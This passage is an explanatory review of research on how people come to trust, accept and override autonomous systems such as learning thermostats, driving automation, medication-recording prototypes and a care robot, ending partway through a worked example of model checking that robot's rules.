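# Human acceptance of autonomous systems in homes, vehicles and medicine: testing, understandable motives and the power to intervene

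## What it means to trust and accept a machine that acts on its own

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include a thermostat that sets its own heating schedule, a household robot that fetches things for an elderly person, a taxi with no driver and a pump that decides how much insulin to deliver. Such machines don't need general intelligence. They differ from a kettle or a pocket calculator because people have delegated a class of decisions to them. Research on why people accept them began with pilots, ship crews and factory operators, and now also covers homes, cars and hospitals.

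SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that classifies automated driving, avoids the word "autonomous" on the grounds that even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands, and so do not govern themselves. One way to avoid this objection is to treat autonomy as delegation, as Israelsen and Ahmed do in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (2018). The user sets the goals and limits, and the machine chooses its actions within them.

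### Trust, reliance and acceptance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and has something to lose. Much of the later research uses this definition. Someone who can check every result, or who has nothing at stake, has no need to trust the agent.

Reliance means leaving a decision to the system instead of making it oneself. Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The process can fail at any step. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

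Acceptance is broader than either. It means being willing to buy a system, use it, keep using it or live alongside it. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless taxi neither buys nor uses it, but the taxi company needs that person's acceptance too.

Trust in a system, willingness to use it and the ability to intervene can each occur without the others. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study of how students choose between human and AI help, recorded students who called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because they had no other option at two in the morning. Students also trusted their human teachers to be right but avoided asking them for fear of judgement. Similarly, a tenant may be sure that a self-scheduling thermostat would heat the flat well but never buy one because the boiler belongs to the landlord. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) points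 out that a driver can be happy to delegate but unable to take back the wheel, while another who distrusts the automation can still be capable of intervening.

Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word to use about machines. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. Lee and See's definition avoids this dispute because it describes an attitude in the person, and people do report that attitude towards machines. The objection still matters, though, because people who trust a doctor usually expect good will and someone to answer for mistakes, and a reliable machine provides neither by itself.

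### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Whether more trust is good depends on what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the machine's capabilities. Over-trust exceeds those capabilities, and under-trust, which they call "distrust", falls short of them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the corresponding failures of behaviour misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people working with the automation.

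Lee and See open with examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit.

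False alarms are often the cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley note that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a monitor watches for a fault that occurs in one hour of every thousand. It catches 99 per cent of faults and sounds by mistake in 1 per cent of the hours without one. Over 1,000 hours it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator could understandably switch it off after a month, despite its accuracy.

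For trust to be well calibrated, Lee and See want more than the right overall level. They also want good resolution, so that a large change in what the machine can do produces a matching change in trust, and specificity, so that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment. A single car may offer cruise control, motorway steering and unattended parking, each with its own limits, and a driver who simply trusts the car as a whole will misjudge at least some of them. Talking interfaces could make this worse. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* raises the possibility that when one conversational agent both gives route advice and helps control the car, drivers who come to trust its advice will also trust its help with control.

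An inclination to trust differs from over-trust and may even protect against it. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

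They also sort the information on which trust can rest into performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on reliability alone is fragile, because a visible failure removes its only support. Understanding a machine's motives makes trust last better. The study behind this last claim concerned close relationships between people, so extending it to machines is an inference, though a plausible one. For example, an owner who knows that a robot mower stops whenever its sensors get wet can tell a precaution from a breakdown.

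Much of the research since then has aimed for calibration. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) object that this neglects the relational side of working with increasingly capable machines, although Lee himself did much to establish the approach.

### When overriding pays

A person overrides a system by replacing its decision with their own. Suppose a device decides correctly in 95 of 100 cases and a user deciding alone is right in 80. If the user never overrides the device, the expected number of correct decisions is 95. If the user overrides it in 20 cases chosen at random, the device is expected to get 76 of the remaining 80 right (80 × 0.95) and the user 16 of the 20 (20 × 0.80), for a total of 92. Each random override therefore lowers the expected total by 0.15, the difference between the two success rates.

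The result changes if the device's errors cluster and the user can see where. Suppose that 90 of the 100 cases are ordinary and ten are odd, perhaps because a sensor is dirty. The device gets 89 of the ordinary cases and six of the odd ones right, while the user gets 72 and eight, so their totals are again 95 and 80. If the user overrides the device only in the ten odd cases, the total rises to 97 (89 + 8), which is better than either achieves alone.

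That gain is small and easy to lose. If the user also mistakes ten ordinary cases for odd ones and overrides there too, the total drops back to about 95.1. Roughly one needless override for every well-placed one is enough to cancel the benefit. (The count treats all mistakes alike. Where one kind of error is far more dangerous than another, a user may sensibly put up with more needless overrides to avoid it.)

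The rule is therefore to override the machine when one's own chance of being right in the particular case is higher. People seem to follow a similar rule, but based on feelings rather than frequencies. In a classic model that *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises, people are more likely to delegate when their trust in the automation exceeds their confidence in themselves. Either feeling can be wrong. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), a harder task may lead people to rely on the automation more, even where they would do better alone, or it may expose more of the machine's errors and lead them to rely on it less. The first tendency would eliminate the gain in the example, since the user would defer in the ten cases where overriding helps.

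### Levels of automation

How much a person can override in time depends on how much the machine does before telling anyone. A garden sprinkler controller can illustrate four rough levels. At the first, it suggests watering the lawn, and the owner turns the tap. At the second, it requests approval and opens the valve only once the owner agrees. At the third, it waters the lawn and reports afterwards. At the fourth, it waters without reporting, and the owner finds out from the grass or the water bill. Only the last two levels fit the definition of an autonomous system, because at the first two a person still approves each action. Each higher level saves the owner some attention but removes a chance to catch a mistake early.

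For cars, SAE International uses a finer scale of six levels. A system's level depends on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, and who takes over when the system cannot continue. Systems at levels 1 to 4 work only within limits the manufacturer sets, such as certain roads, speeds or weather.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does while switched on | What the person must do |
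|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest and supervise |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch throughout and step in when needed |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving within its limits | Stay ready to take over on request |
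| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving within its limits and reaches a safe stop by itself if it cannot go on | Nothing |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives wherever a typically skilled human could | Nothing |

The changes that matter most to the person in the seat come at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road, a task people find hard to sustain when the car steers. The person must still be available, because the car can request a handover, in which control passes from the system to the person. At Level 4 the person no longer has to be available, so a driverless taxi has to operate without handovers.

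The level numbers are easy to misread. Manufacturers assign the levels, and SAE International states that no complete set of tests could establish them. A level describes how the work is meant to be divided, so a person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still formally required to respond. A higher number also does not mean a better machine. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because their surroundings are so simple.

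The power to intervene also changes along the scale. Up to Level 3, the system gives up control as soon as the person asks. At Levels 4 and 5 it may delay, for example until it has finished a tight curve or left a convoy of closely spaced vehicles. Some vehicles at these levels have no driving controls for passengers, who may only be able to demand a stop.

### How researchers measure acceptance

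Nobody can observe acceptance directly, so researchers use stand-ins: questionnaires, observed use, overrides and abandonment.

Questionnaires are cheap and reach people who have never used the machine, but the respondents' inexperience is also a weakness. *Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles* (Hoppe, Hagemann and colleagues, 2024) cites a German survey of 1,000 people in which around half would not use an autonomous vehicle or were unsure, and notes that few respondents to such surveys have any experience of one.

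Stated trust predicts behaviour poorly. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* reports an experiment in which trust stayed flat while dependence rose and fell with the machine's reliability. Its participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's advice, which may have changed how they judged that advice. The findings disagree about whether trust or dependence changes more with reliability, but either way, a trust rating is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

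A US Army experiment found the same gap between trust and use among professionals. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 military aviators a simulated flying job with four subtasks, each of which they could hand to automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Neither the aviators' general inclination to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. The situation did predict use, with aviators delegating more on fast-changing subtasks such as tracking and following the system's prompts more when their workload was high. With only 17 people, the study could have missed a modest link between trust and use, but the result fits Patton and Wickens's review.

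Measuring how much people use a device, such as the hours it is switched on, avoids relying on what they say about it but does not show why they use it. Some people use machines they distrust because an employer requires it or because they have no alternative, and hours of use do not distinguish them from willing users.

Overrides seem more informative, but they are an ambiguous measure of trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review, describes the usual interpretation, that taking over indicates distrust and leaving the system uncorrected indicates reliance. But a driver who does not intervene may be confident in the car or may be asleep. The number of overrides also doesn't show how skillfully people chose them. In the arithmetic above, one user lowered the score with 20 random overrides, while another raised it with ten well-chosen ones. For this reason, *Measuring the Human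 Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of people working with AI must score both how well they catch its errors and how well they leave its correct output alone.

Abandonment is hard evidence, but it comes late. The figures also combine people who lost trust with people who moved house or could no longer afford the supplies. Departures distort the other measures too, because a survey taken after unhappy users have left will overstate satisfaction.

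### Why good performance is not enough

In an article for The Conversation, the computer scientist Michael Winikoff argues that people will not come to trust autonomous machines just because they work. He says people also need verification, explanations and recourse when things go wrong.

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, by proof, simulation or test. Winikoff's example is a mathematical guarantee that a car will never accelerate when it knows that another car is directly ahead. This guarantee applies only when the car has detected the other vehicle, so a car whose sensors miss the vehicle in front could satisfy the guarantee and still hit it. Verification also takes the requirements as given. Checking whether they are the right ones for the people who will use the machine is a separate step, called validation.

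According to Winikoff, explanations matter most when a system's behaviour is correct but looks wrong. For example, software that assigns rescuers after a disaster may send one of them somewhere that seems pointless to that person but is right for the operation as a whole. Unless the software gives a reason, the rescuer is unlikely to trust the assignment. However, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 study in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations whether these were right or wrong. How a machine should explain its actions is therefore itself a research problem.

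Recourse is a way to get compensation after harm. Winikoff argues that because no system is perfect, people can trust one only if they have recourse when it fails. He suggests the courts or a form of insurance, perhaps modelled on New Zealand's accident compensation, and worries that a lawsuit could pit one injured person against a multinational company. The power to override a machine, switch it off or reduce its autonomy works before the damage is done, which makes it the more urgent protection with a car or a drug pump. Testing, understandable reasons and the power to intervene let ordinary users judge whether a machine is reliable and limit the harm if it isn't.

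Winikoff calls his prerequisites educated guesses because nobody had yet tested them experimentally. They seem too strong as claims about what people need before they will trust a system, since the crew of the Royal Majesty kept trusting a navigation system that had already failed. They are more convincing as conditions for justified trust. Hoppe and colleagues describe a related mismatch between engineers, who define trustworthiness as measurable properties such as reliability, safety and security, and ordinary people, who judge a vehicle's abilities, benevolence and integrity. A safety certificate can therefore satisfy engineers without easing the public's doubts.

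People also judge the company behind the machine. In *Applied artificial intelligence and trust*, Hengstler, Enkel and Duelli (2016) used nine cases from the transport and medical technology industries to study how firms foster trust in autonomous vehicles and medical assistance devices. They concluded that this trust has two parts: trust in the technology, and trust in the innovating firm and its communication. A firm can foster trust without improving its product, so good publicity can lead people to over-trust a mediocre machine.

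## Thermostats and medicine reminders: how much a home may do unasked

Most mistakes a machine makes at home only cause discomfort or waste money, so people can experiment with how much they delegate. The learning thermostat was among the first autonomous systems that ordinary households bought, and its early owners discovered problems that recur with riskier devices. Medicine reminders are also used at home, but a wrong entry in a record can lead someone to skip a dose or take it twice.

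### How a thermostat learns a schedule

The Nest thermostat went on sale in October 2011 for $249, when a standard programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) describes it as the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Its Auto-Schedule feature records the temperature changes people make, produces a schedule after about a week and revises it as they make more changes. Its Auto-Away feature switches to a temperature the owner has chosen for an empty home if a motion sensor in the wall unit detects no movement for about two hours. Owners can edit the schedule by hand or turn the learning off.

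The manufacturer did not publish the algorithm, but a simplified one shows why learning from the dial is hard. Suppose a household normally keeps its living room at 20°C on Friday evenings, but one Friday somebody sets it to 16°C because the room is full of party guests. A thermostat that copies the latest setting will make the room too cold the following Friday, while one that averages the last four Fridays will choose 19°C and stay slightly too cold until the party drops out of the average. Averaging over more weeks shrinks this error but delays the response to real changes. If the household decides to keep the room at 16°C for good, the four-week average already takes four weeks to reach it.

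No averaging period solves this, because on the first evening a party and a new habit both produce the same data, a single turn of the dial, and only the person who turned it knows the reason. Auto-Away has a similar limitation because its sensor detects only movement within its range. It can't distinguish someone who works for two hours in another room from someone who has gone out.

### Living with the Nest

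Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 American households between February and September 2012. In ten households the main user also kept a three-week diary of comings and goings, changes to the thermostat and reactions to it. Eight of those ten had owned it for less than three weeks, so the diaries mostly cover the period when it was first learning. The main users were 18 men and one woman, and the participants were mostly well off and good with technology. Less technical owners would probably have found the thermostat at least as hard to understand.

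One man who was happy with his Nest thermostat in February was considering uninstalling it by August. His pregnant daughter had come to stay, the family had turned the temperature down for her, and the thermostat had treated this as a daily preference. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he told the researchers. Another participant called the device "arrogant" because it would not hold the temperature set for that evening. Roughly, the first thermostat learned too fast and the second too slowly.

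Participants also struggled to understand what the device was doing. They did not know whether it had finished learning, whether frequent changes would confuse it or how it combined the adjustments of several residents. Some formed theories they could not check. One man suspected he had trained Auto-Away to stay off by telling it too often that he was at home, but months later he blamed the position of the wall unit instead. Another deleted some temporary changes from his schedule, found that the learning had stopped and assumed it was his fault.

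A man working at home noticed the room had reached about 80°F (27°C) because Auto-Away had switched on. He turned the feature off, then walked past the sensor once an hour for six hours in case that had not worked. A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. He regretted disabling Auto-Away but left it off because he expected it to fail again. This is disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, and it followed from a failure he could feel, while the cooling wasted without the feature was much easier to miss.

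Only one of the 19 households had abandoned its Nest, and most people adapted to the device. Nine participants, many of whom kept regular hours, said that it remembered their settings well enough, while eight said that the learning did not work well. People in both groups edited the schedule by hand. One man erased everything after the first week and then changed the temperature no more than three times a day, so that the thermostat had less to memorise. But participants praised the display and the phone control much more than the learning, so their acceptance of the product is weak evidence of whether they accepted its autonomy.

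Many participants also could not tell whether the thermostat saved energy. Four of the ten diary households wasted some when Auto-Away failed to switch on while they were out. Savings seemed to come mostly from people's own attention to their energy use. One participant saw in the device's energy history that his air conditioner was running ten or more hours a day. He raised the setting by one degree, and it then ran for six or seven. Most participants lost this kind of interest once the schedule had settled.

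Yang and Newman suggest letting users mark a change as an exception, so that the thermostat applies it but does not learn from it. This would supply the information that the averaging thermostat lacks. The option would be simple to build, although people may not know at the time whether a change is exceptional. They also suggest explaining the system in small pieces during ordinary use, because people rarely want to study a thermostat until something goes wrong. For example, a Nest could display "Fridays will now be 16°C" when someone turns the dial.

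Later measurements of energy use were more encouraging. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* reports on a pilot that the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency, ran with a local utility in Pasco, Washington, from 2013 to 2015. Meters recorded lower average indoor temperatures, shorter running times for heat pumps and significant savings in the average home. However, the savings varied widely between homes, and people adjusted their settings both up and down after getting the thermostat. The average result is therefore weak evidence of how the thermostat will perform in a particular home.

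### When someone outside the home changes the setting

A thermostat connected to the internet can also take instructions from its manufacturer or an electricity company. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes a feature that adjusts a household's scheduled temperatures over several weeks, reducing heating and cooling use by 5 to 10 per cent on average. The manufacturer based these figures on a field trial for heating and a simulation for cooling. Users can change the temperature or the schedule at any time.

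That freedom only helps people who notice the change. Yang and Newman point out that residents usually notice a thermostat's own adjustments afterwards, if at all, and a shift spread over weeks is even harder to spot. A low number of overrides may therefore mean only that few people noticed.

Changes during peak demand are more abrupt. On a hot afternoon, when air conditioners strain the grid, a utility may raise the cooling temperature for a few hours in homes that have joined its programme. A resident who overrides the change may agree that the grid needs relief and simply want to be cool, so an override no longer means that the machine made a mistake. The utility also has a reason to discourage overrides, because it must then find the power elsewhere. Residents therefore need to know before they join how much and for how long the temperature may change, and whether they can refuse.

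In *Breaching the Future*, Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019) showed focus groups totalling 32 people cheerful and disastrous versions of an automated home belonging to a fictional resident, Donald. Participants repeatedly worried about whose interests the machine serves. One thought Donald might accept energy-saving measures if they lowered his bills but object if their purpose was to protect the environment. Another pointed out that people in managed housing already have little say, since the landlord can put solar panels on the roof without asking them.

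The participants wanted to know, before or during an action, what the home was doing, why and for whom. They did not want a technical account of the system. Nilsson and colleagues recruited university staff and visitors to a technology festival to talk about imaginary homes, so the discussions can help identify objections but can't show how common those objections are.

### A simulated house that contradicts its owner

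Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, tested what happens in an interaction conflict, when a home system contradicts something the resident has just done. For example, the resident turns on a lamp and the system turns it off to save energy.

Volunteers did small tasks in a simulated 3D living room on a computer or phone, then answered questionnaires about trust and acceptance. The researchers varied how much the house did on its own (the four levels below), how often it acted or displayed a message (once or twice in a session, or at least five times), and how much conflict occurred (at most one mild conflict, or more than three conflicts). This gave 16 combinations. The experiment collected 324 responses in the winter of 2018. After the researchers removed hurried, inconsistent and suspicious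 responses, the analysis covered 128 people, or about eight per combination.

| Level | What the simulated house did | Mean trust score | Mean acceptance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carried out the resident's commands only | 6.71 | 3.93 |
| 1 | Gave information or suggestions | 5.12 | 3.75 |
| 2 | Proposed an action and waited for a yes or no | 6.35 | 4.43 |
| 3 | Acted without notice or any chance to refuse | 5.83 | 3.89 |

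The house that proposed an action and waited had the highest acceptance score. The house that only gave information or suggestions earned the least trust, perhaps because its messages were too frequent. In one version, a warning about energy use appeared every 30 seconds. The scores therefore do not fall steadily as automation rises.

Conflict lowered average trust from 6.30 to 5.70 and acceptance from 4.24 to 3.76. When there was little conflict, people trusted the house that acted without notice about as much as the one that only obeyed, but when conflict was frequent, they trusted it significantly less. Halvachi and colleagues conclude that a home should hand back control when conflicts are likely. Their data only partly support this, because even with frequent conflict, trust did not differ significantly between the house that waited for approval and the one that acted without notice.

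The analysis found no significant overall effect of automation frequency on trust or acceptance, although the paper's abstract reports an effect on trust. The researchers suspect that participants may not have noticed the difference in frequency. The experiment was also a mild test of conflict, because the instructions had warned participants that the house might refuse some commands, and nobody had to live with the effects of a refusal, such as a dark room. The participants were mostly male and 26 years old on average.

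### Recording a dose of medicine

In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, You and Zhou (2026) studied similar choices where errors matter more. They built and compared three versions of a prototype that recognises a medicine and records that the person has taken it. One version recorded a dose only after the user confirmed it. Another recorded the dose automatically but offered an undo button. The fully automatic version started recognition by itself and recorded the dose with neither confirmation nor a routine undo. All three displayed a warning when the user picked the wrong medicine.

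Participants used placebos or empty containers to act out a dose taken on time, a late dose with reminders and a wrong medicine. The study collected 53 responses, but only 32 people tried all three versions, and some comparisons include only the 27 who answered every relevant question. The ratings below are averages on a five-point scale.

| Measure | Confirm first | Automatic with undo | Fully automatic |
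|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and reliance | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Autonomy and control | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Privacy and transparency | 3.71 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Dignity and respect | 3.97 | 4.12 | 3.34 |
| Safety and reassurance | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Interruption (higher means more) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |
| People who ranked it first | 12 | 17 | 3 |

People found the fully automatic version the least interruptive but liked it least. The difference in trust was small, and statistically clear only between the fully automatic version and the one with undo. Autonomy ratings fell much more, but partly because some of the questions were about whether users could confirm or undo actions, which the fully automatic version did not allow. Ratings for dignity and safety, which do not have this problem, also fell.

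You and Zhou write that trust varied across the medication scenarios, but participants rated trust once per version, after acting out all three situations, so there is no separate score for a late dose or a wrong medicine. The best evidence about situations comes from a question about which actions the system should automate. Reminders got the most votes for full automation, with 25. Warnings about incorrect doses got the most votes for requiring confirmation, with 20, and detecting a wrong medicine got 18. Routine recording of doses got 18 votes for each option, which may help explain why an undo button appealed to so many people.

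The preferences of 11 older adults who were interviewed differed from the overall ranking. Five preferred the fully automatic version, three chose undo and three chose confirmation. Those who wanted full automation mentioned busy routines, poor memory and difficulty pressing small buttons. A confirmation screen makes it harder for someone with a hand tremor to take their medicine. Those who wanted to confirm every dose worried about constant monitoring and data leaving the house, and one interview led the researchers to suggest a physical offline switch. But some who favoured full automation also wanted the system to ask before changing a prescription or sharing data.

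You and Zhou set the limits of automation by how routine an action is and how serious a mistake would be.

| | A mistake matters little | A mistake matters a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Routine action | Act and give clear feedback | Act, but offer immediate undo or review |
| Rare action | Act, with review or an explanation | Ask for explicit confirmation first |

Under these rules, a system may send ordinary reminders by itself and record doses with an undo button, but it must ask before changing a prescription or sharing records. If someone picks up the wrong medicine, it should step in with a visible warning that the person can challenge. You and Zhou designed the three situations around these rules and did not test how well people caught recognition errors. The results therefore show that people like such systems, but not whether the rules prevent harm.

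Another limit of undo is that it can correct a medicine record but cannot reverse a dose someone has already swallowed. A system may also record a dose as taken when the person has only removed it from the box, and somebody then has to notice the error before a relative or doctor relies on it. Overriding an insulin pump is harder, because the pump delivers the drug itself.

The same rules suggest that the original Nest could reasonably adjust the heating without asking, since the task is routine and a mistake matters little to most people, but that it gave too little feedback about what it had learned. The right amount of automation depends on who lives in the home as well as on the device. If a resident is frail or there is a newborn baby, the temperature matters more, and the same thermostat should offer an easy way to undo its changes.

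### How much control is enough

People may want control over a machine partly because they are slow to forgive its mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants avoided the algorithm even when they had seen it outperform the human. The man who gave up on Auto-Away after one hot afternoon behaved in much the same way.

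In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) then tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could change its estimates. They asked 288 people to estimate how 20 real school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student, and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model, and were told that its estimates were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 per cent chose the model when they could not change its estimates, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles and 73 per cent when they could overrule ten of the 20.

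A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how small the permitted adjustment could be and still attract people to the model. When people could not adjust its estimates, 47 per cent chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71, 71 and 68 per cent chose it. The limit of 2 was nearly as attractive as the limit of 10, although it hardly changes an estimate that is typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles. Most of those who chose the model did not use the full adjustment allowed, and those with a limit of 2 moved the estimates by 1.33 on average.

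In a third experiment, 818 people made ten estimates, learned how far off they had been and then chose a method for ten more. People who had been able to adjust the model's estimates in the first round were more satisfied than those who had not, whether or not their adjustments were limited. In the second round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for those who adjusted within a limit of 10 percentiles, 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgement. The model alone would have done about as well as the limited adjusters. The limit kept people from making the estimates much worse, and being able to adjust them a little kept people using the model.

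The preference also applies to forecasts made by people. In a further experiment, the option to adjust the forecasts raised the share of people who chose the model's from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who chose another person's from 21 to 41 per cent. People seem to dislike committing to any judgement that they know is fallible and cannot adjust.

Later studies support the main result, though not uniformly. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* repeated the experiment and confirmed that people use an algorithm more when they can modify its output. Influence over its input helped much less. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, similarly distinguish control over results from control over how the tool is built. *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, a replication on two platforms for paid online participants,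 only partly confirmed the benefit of controlling results and raised concerns about reproducibility. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) used a different prediction task and suggests that a tangible sense of control may reduce aversion more than showing people how the model works.

The distinction between input and output matters for thermostats. Someone who teaches a Nest by turning the dial only at chosen moments is influencing its input, with delayed and uncertain results. If the forecasting results carry over, an owner would value a dial that reliably sets tonight's temperature more than the chance to train next week's schedule. The original Nest combined the two by learning from every correction, whereas participants in the forecasting experiments could change one estimate without affecting the next.

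The forecasters in these experiments also knew nothing that was missing from the model's data, whereas residents know about the party and the pregnant daughter. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. A thermostat that allowed only a two-degree correction could leave someone with a fever too hot or too cold. The forecasters' estimates could be checked against students' actual test results, but the right temperature for a bedroom depends largely on what its occupant wants. The experiments are better evidence that a little control makes people willing to use a machine than that this much control is enough at home.

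They also give manufacturers an easy way to win acceptance. If people respond to an adjustment of 2 percentiles almost as they do to one of 10, a company can make its product more attractive, but no better, by adding a nearly useless setting. In the third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model also rated its accuracy more highly relative to their own, although the model was the same for everyone. Buyers therefore have good reason to check what a control changes, and whether it works in the situations where the machine is likely to be wrong.

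### Who may override whom

The forecasters worked alone, but homes often have several residents, and one person's override may make another uncomfortable. A thermostat that can't tell who changed the setting treats all the changes as one person's preferences. If one resident keeps choosing 22°C and another 18°C, a thermostat that averages their choices will set the temperature to 20°C, which neither chose.

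Yang and Newman found that the person who had bought the Nest usually managed it, while others in the home often used it like an ordinary thermostat. One father set the schedule by hand because he did not want the device to learn from his family. He thought they set the temperature needlessly high or low and forgot to adjust it before going out. This may have saved energy, but it also took away the others' influence over the schedule. The researchers interviewed a second resident in only four of the 19 households, so their account mostly reflects the view of the person who managed the thermostat.

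The question becomes more pressing when a home system can spend money. Participants in Nilsson and colleagues' focus groups imagined five-year-olds ordering chocolate and popcorn from a voice assistant, and one said that the system should know who would end up paying. Nilsson and colleagues conclude that a home system has to respect the different rights of the people in each household. That is difficult to program, because families rarely write these rights down, and they change them as children grow up.

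Any simple rule for settling such conflicts fails in some cases. If the latest command wins, as with an ordinary dial, two residents can keep undoing each other's changes. If the account holder always wins, a guest or tenant may be unable to warm their own bedroom. Giving priority to whoever pays makes sense for shopping, but it would leave a cold teenager with no say over the heating. A sensible arrangement would probably vary by decision, with the payer approving purchases and each room's occupant setting its temperature within limits the household has agreed on.

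With medicine, the person whose body is at stake has a stronger claim to decide. You and Zhou's prototype let caregivers see the record of doses but not change it. One older interviewee valued automatic records because they let family members keep an eye on medication, while another liked the automatic version because it reduced his or her dependence on the family's monitoring. The same record can thus serve both a relative who wants to watch and a patient who wants to be left alone, so the patient should decide who sees it for as long as he or she is able.

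Participants in the focus groups also wanted an off switch, for example to override a car that refuses to start for a driver who has been drinking, even when a passenger is bleeding to death. But they soon saw that a simple switch would not do, because nobody wanted one that could shut down a car at 70 miles an hour. One participant instead proposed a "sliding scale" of smartness, though in a shared home someone would still have to decide who may adjust it.

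## A care robot in a test house: proving its rules and watching people obey it

Unlike a thermostat, which controls one quantity, a household robot has many jobs, and they can conflict. The Care-O-bot, a robot butler from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, has an arm, a tray, coloured lights and a synthetic voice. At the University of Hertfordshire it worked in the Robot House, a suburban house near Hatfield with more than 50 sensors that detect, for example, an open fridge, a person on the sofa or a flushing toilet. A British research project used robots like this one to study whether they would behave as intended and whether people would trust them sensibly. According to Dixon's *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants*, a Liverpool team worked on mathematical proof, a Bristol team on simulation and a Hertfordshire team on studies with people.

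The Care-O-bot's everyday decisions came from 31 rules, each a list of conditions followed by a list of actions. Dixon, Webster and colleagues describe one in *The fridge door is open*. If the fridge has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot has not yet alerted anyone, it turns its light yellow, drives to the living room, turns the light white and announces "The fridge door is open!" It then offers on a screen to go to the kitchen or wait.

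The robot can follow only one rule at a time, so each rule has a priority between 0 and 90. The fridge alert has priority 60, and answering the doorbell has priority 70. Some rules, such as driving to the kitchen on request, stop when the conditions for a higher-priority rule become true. Others, including the fridge alert, always finish once they start.

### How a model checker searches

Engineers could run the robot a hundred times to test these rules and still miss the one combination of events that causes trouble. Model checking examines every possible combination in a simplified mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings.

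Suppose someone has left the fridge open and only two other facts matter: whether the doorbell is ringing and whether the robot has told the person about the fridge. That gives four possible states. The doorbell rule outranks the fridge alert, and the bell may start or stop at any step.

| State | Doorbell | Person told? | What the robot does | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Silent | No | Announces that the fridge is open | C or D |
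| B | Ringing | No | Answers the door | A or B |
| C | Silent | Yes | Nothing | C or D |
| D | Ringing | Yes | Answers the door | C or D |

The next step is to state the requirement exactly. In words, it is "if the fridge is open, the person is always eventually told". In temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, this becomes □(fridge open → ◇ person told). The box means "at every moment from now on", the arrow "if … then", and the diamond "now or at some later moment".

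The model checker, a computer program, then explores every state the system can reach. Here it starts from both A and B, since the bell may or may not be ringing when the fridge is left open. From A, the robot tells the person at the next step. From B, the system can move to A or stay in B. Because the number of states is finite, any endless run in which the person is never told must eventually repeat a state. The program therefore only has to look for a loop of "not told" states, and B leading back to B is one.

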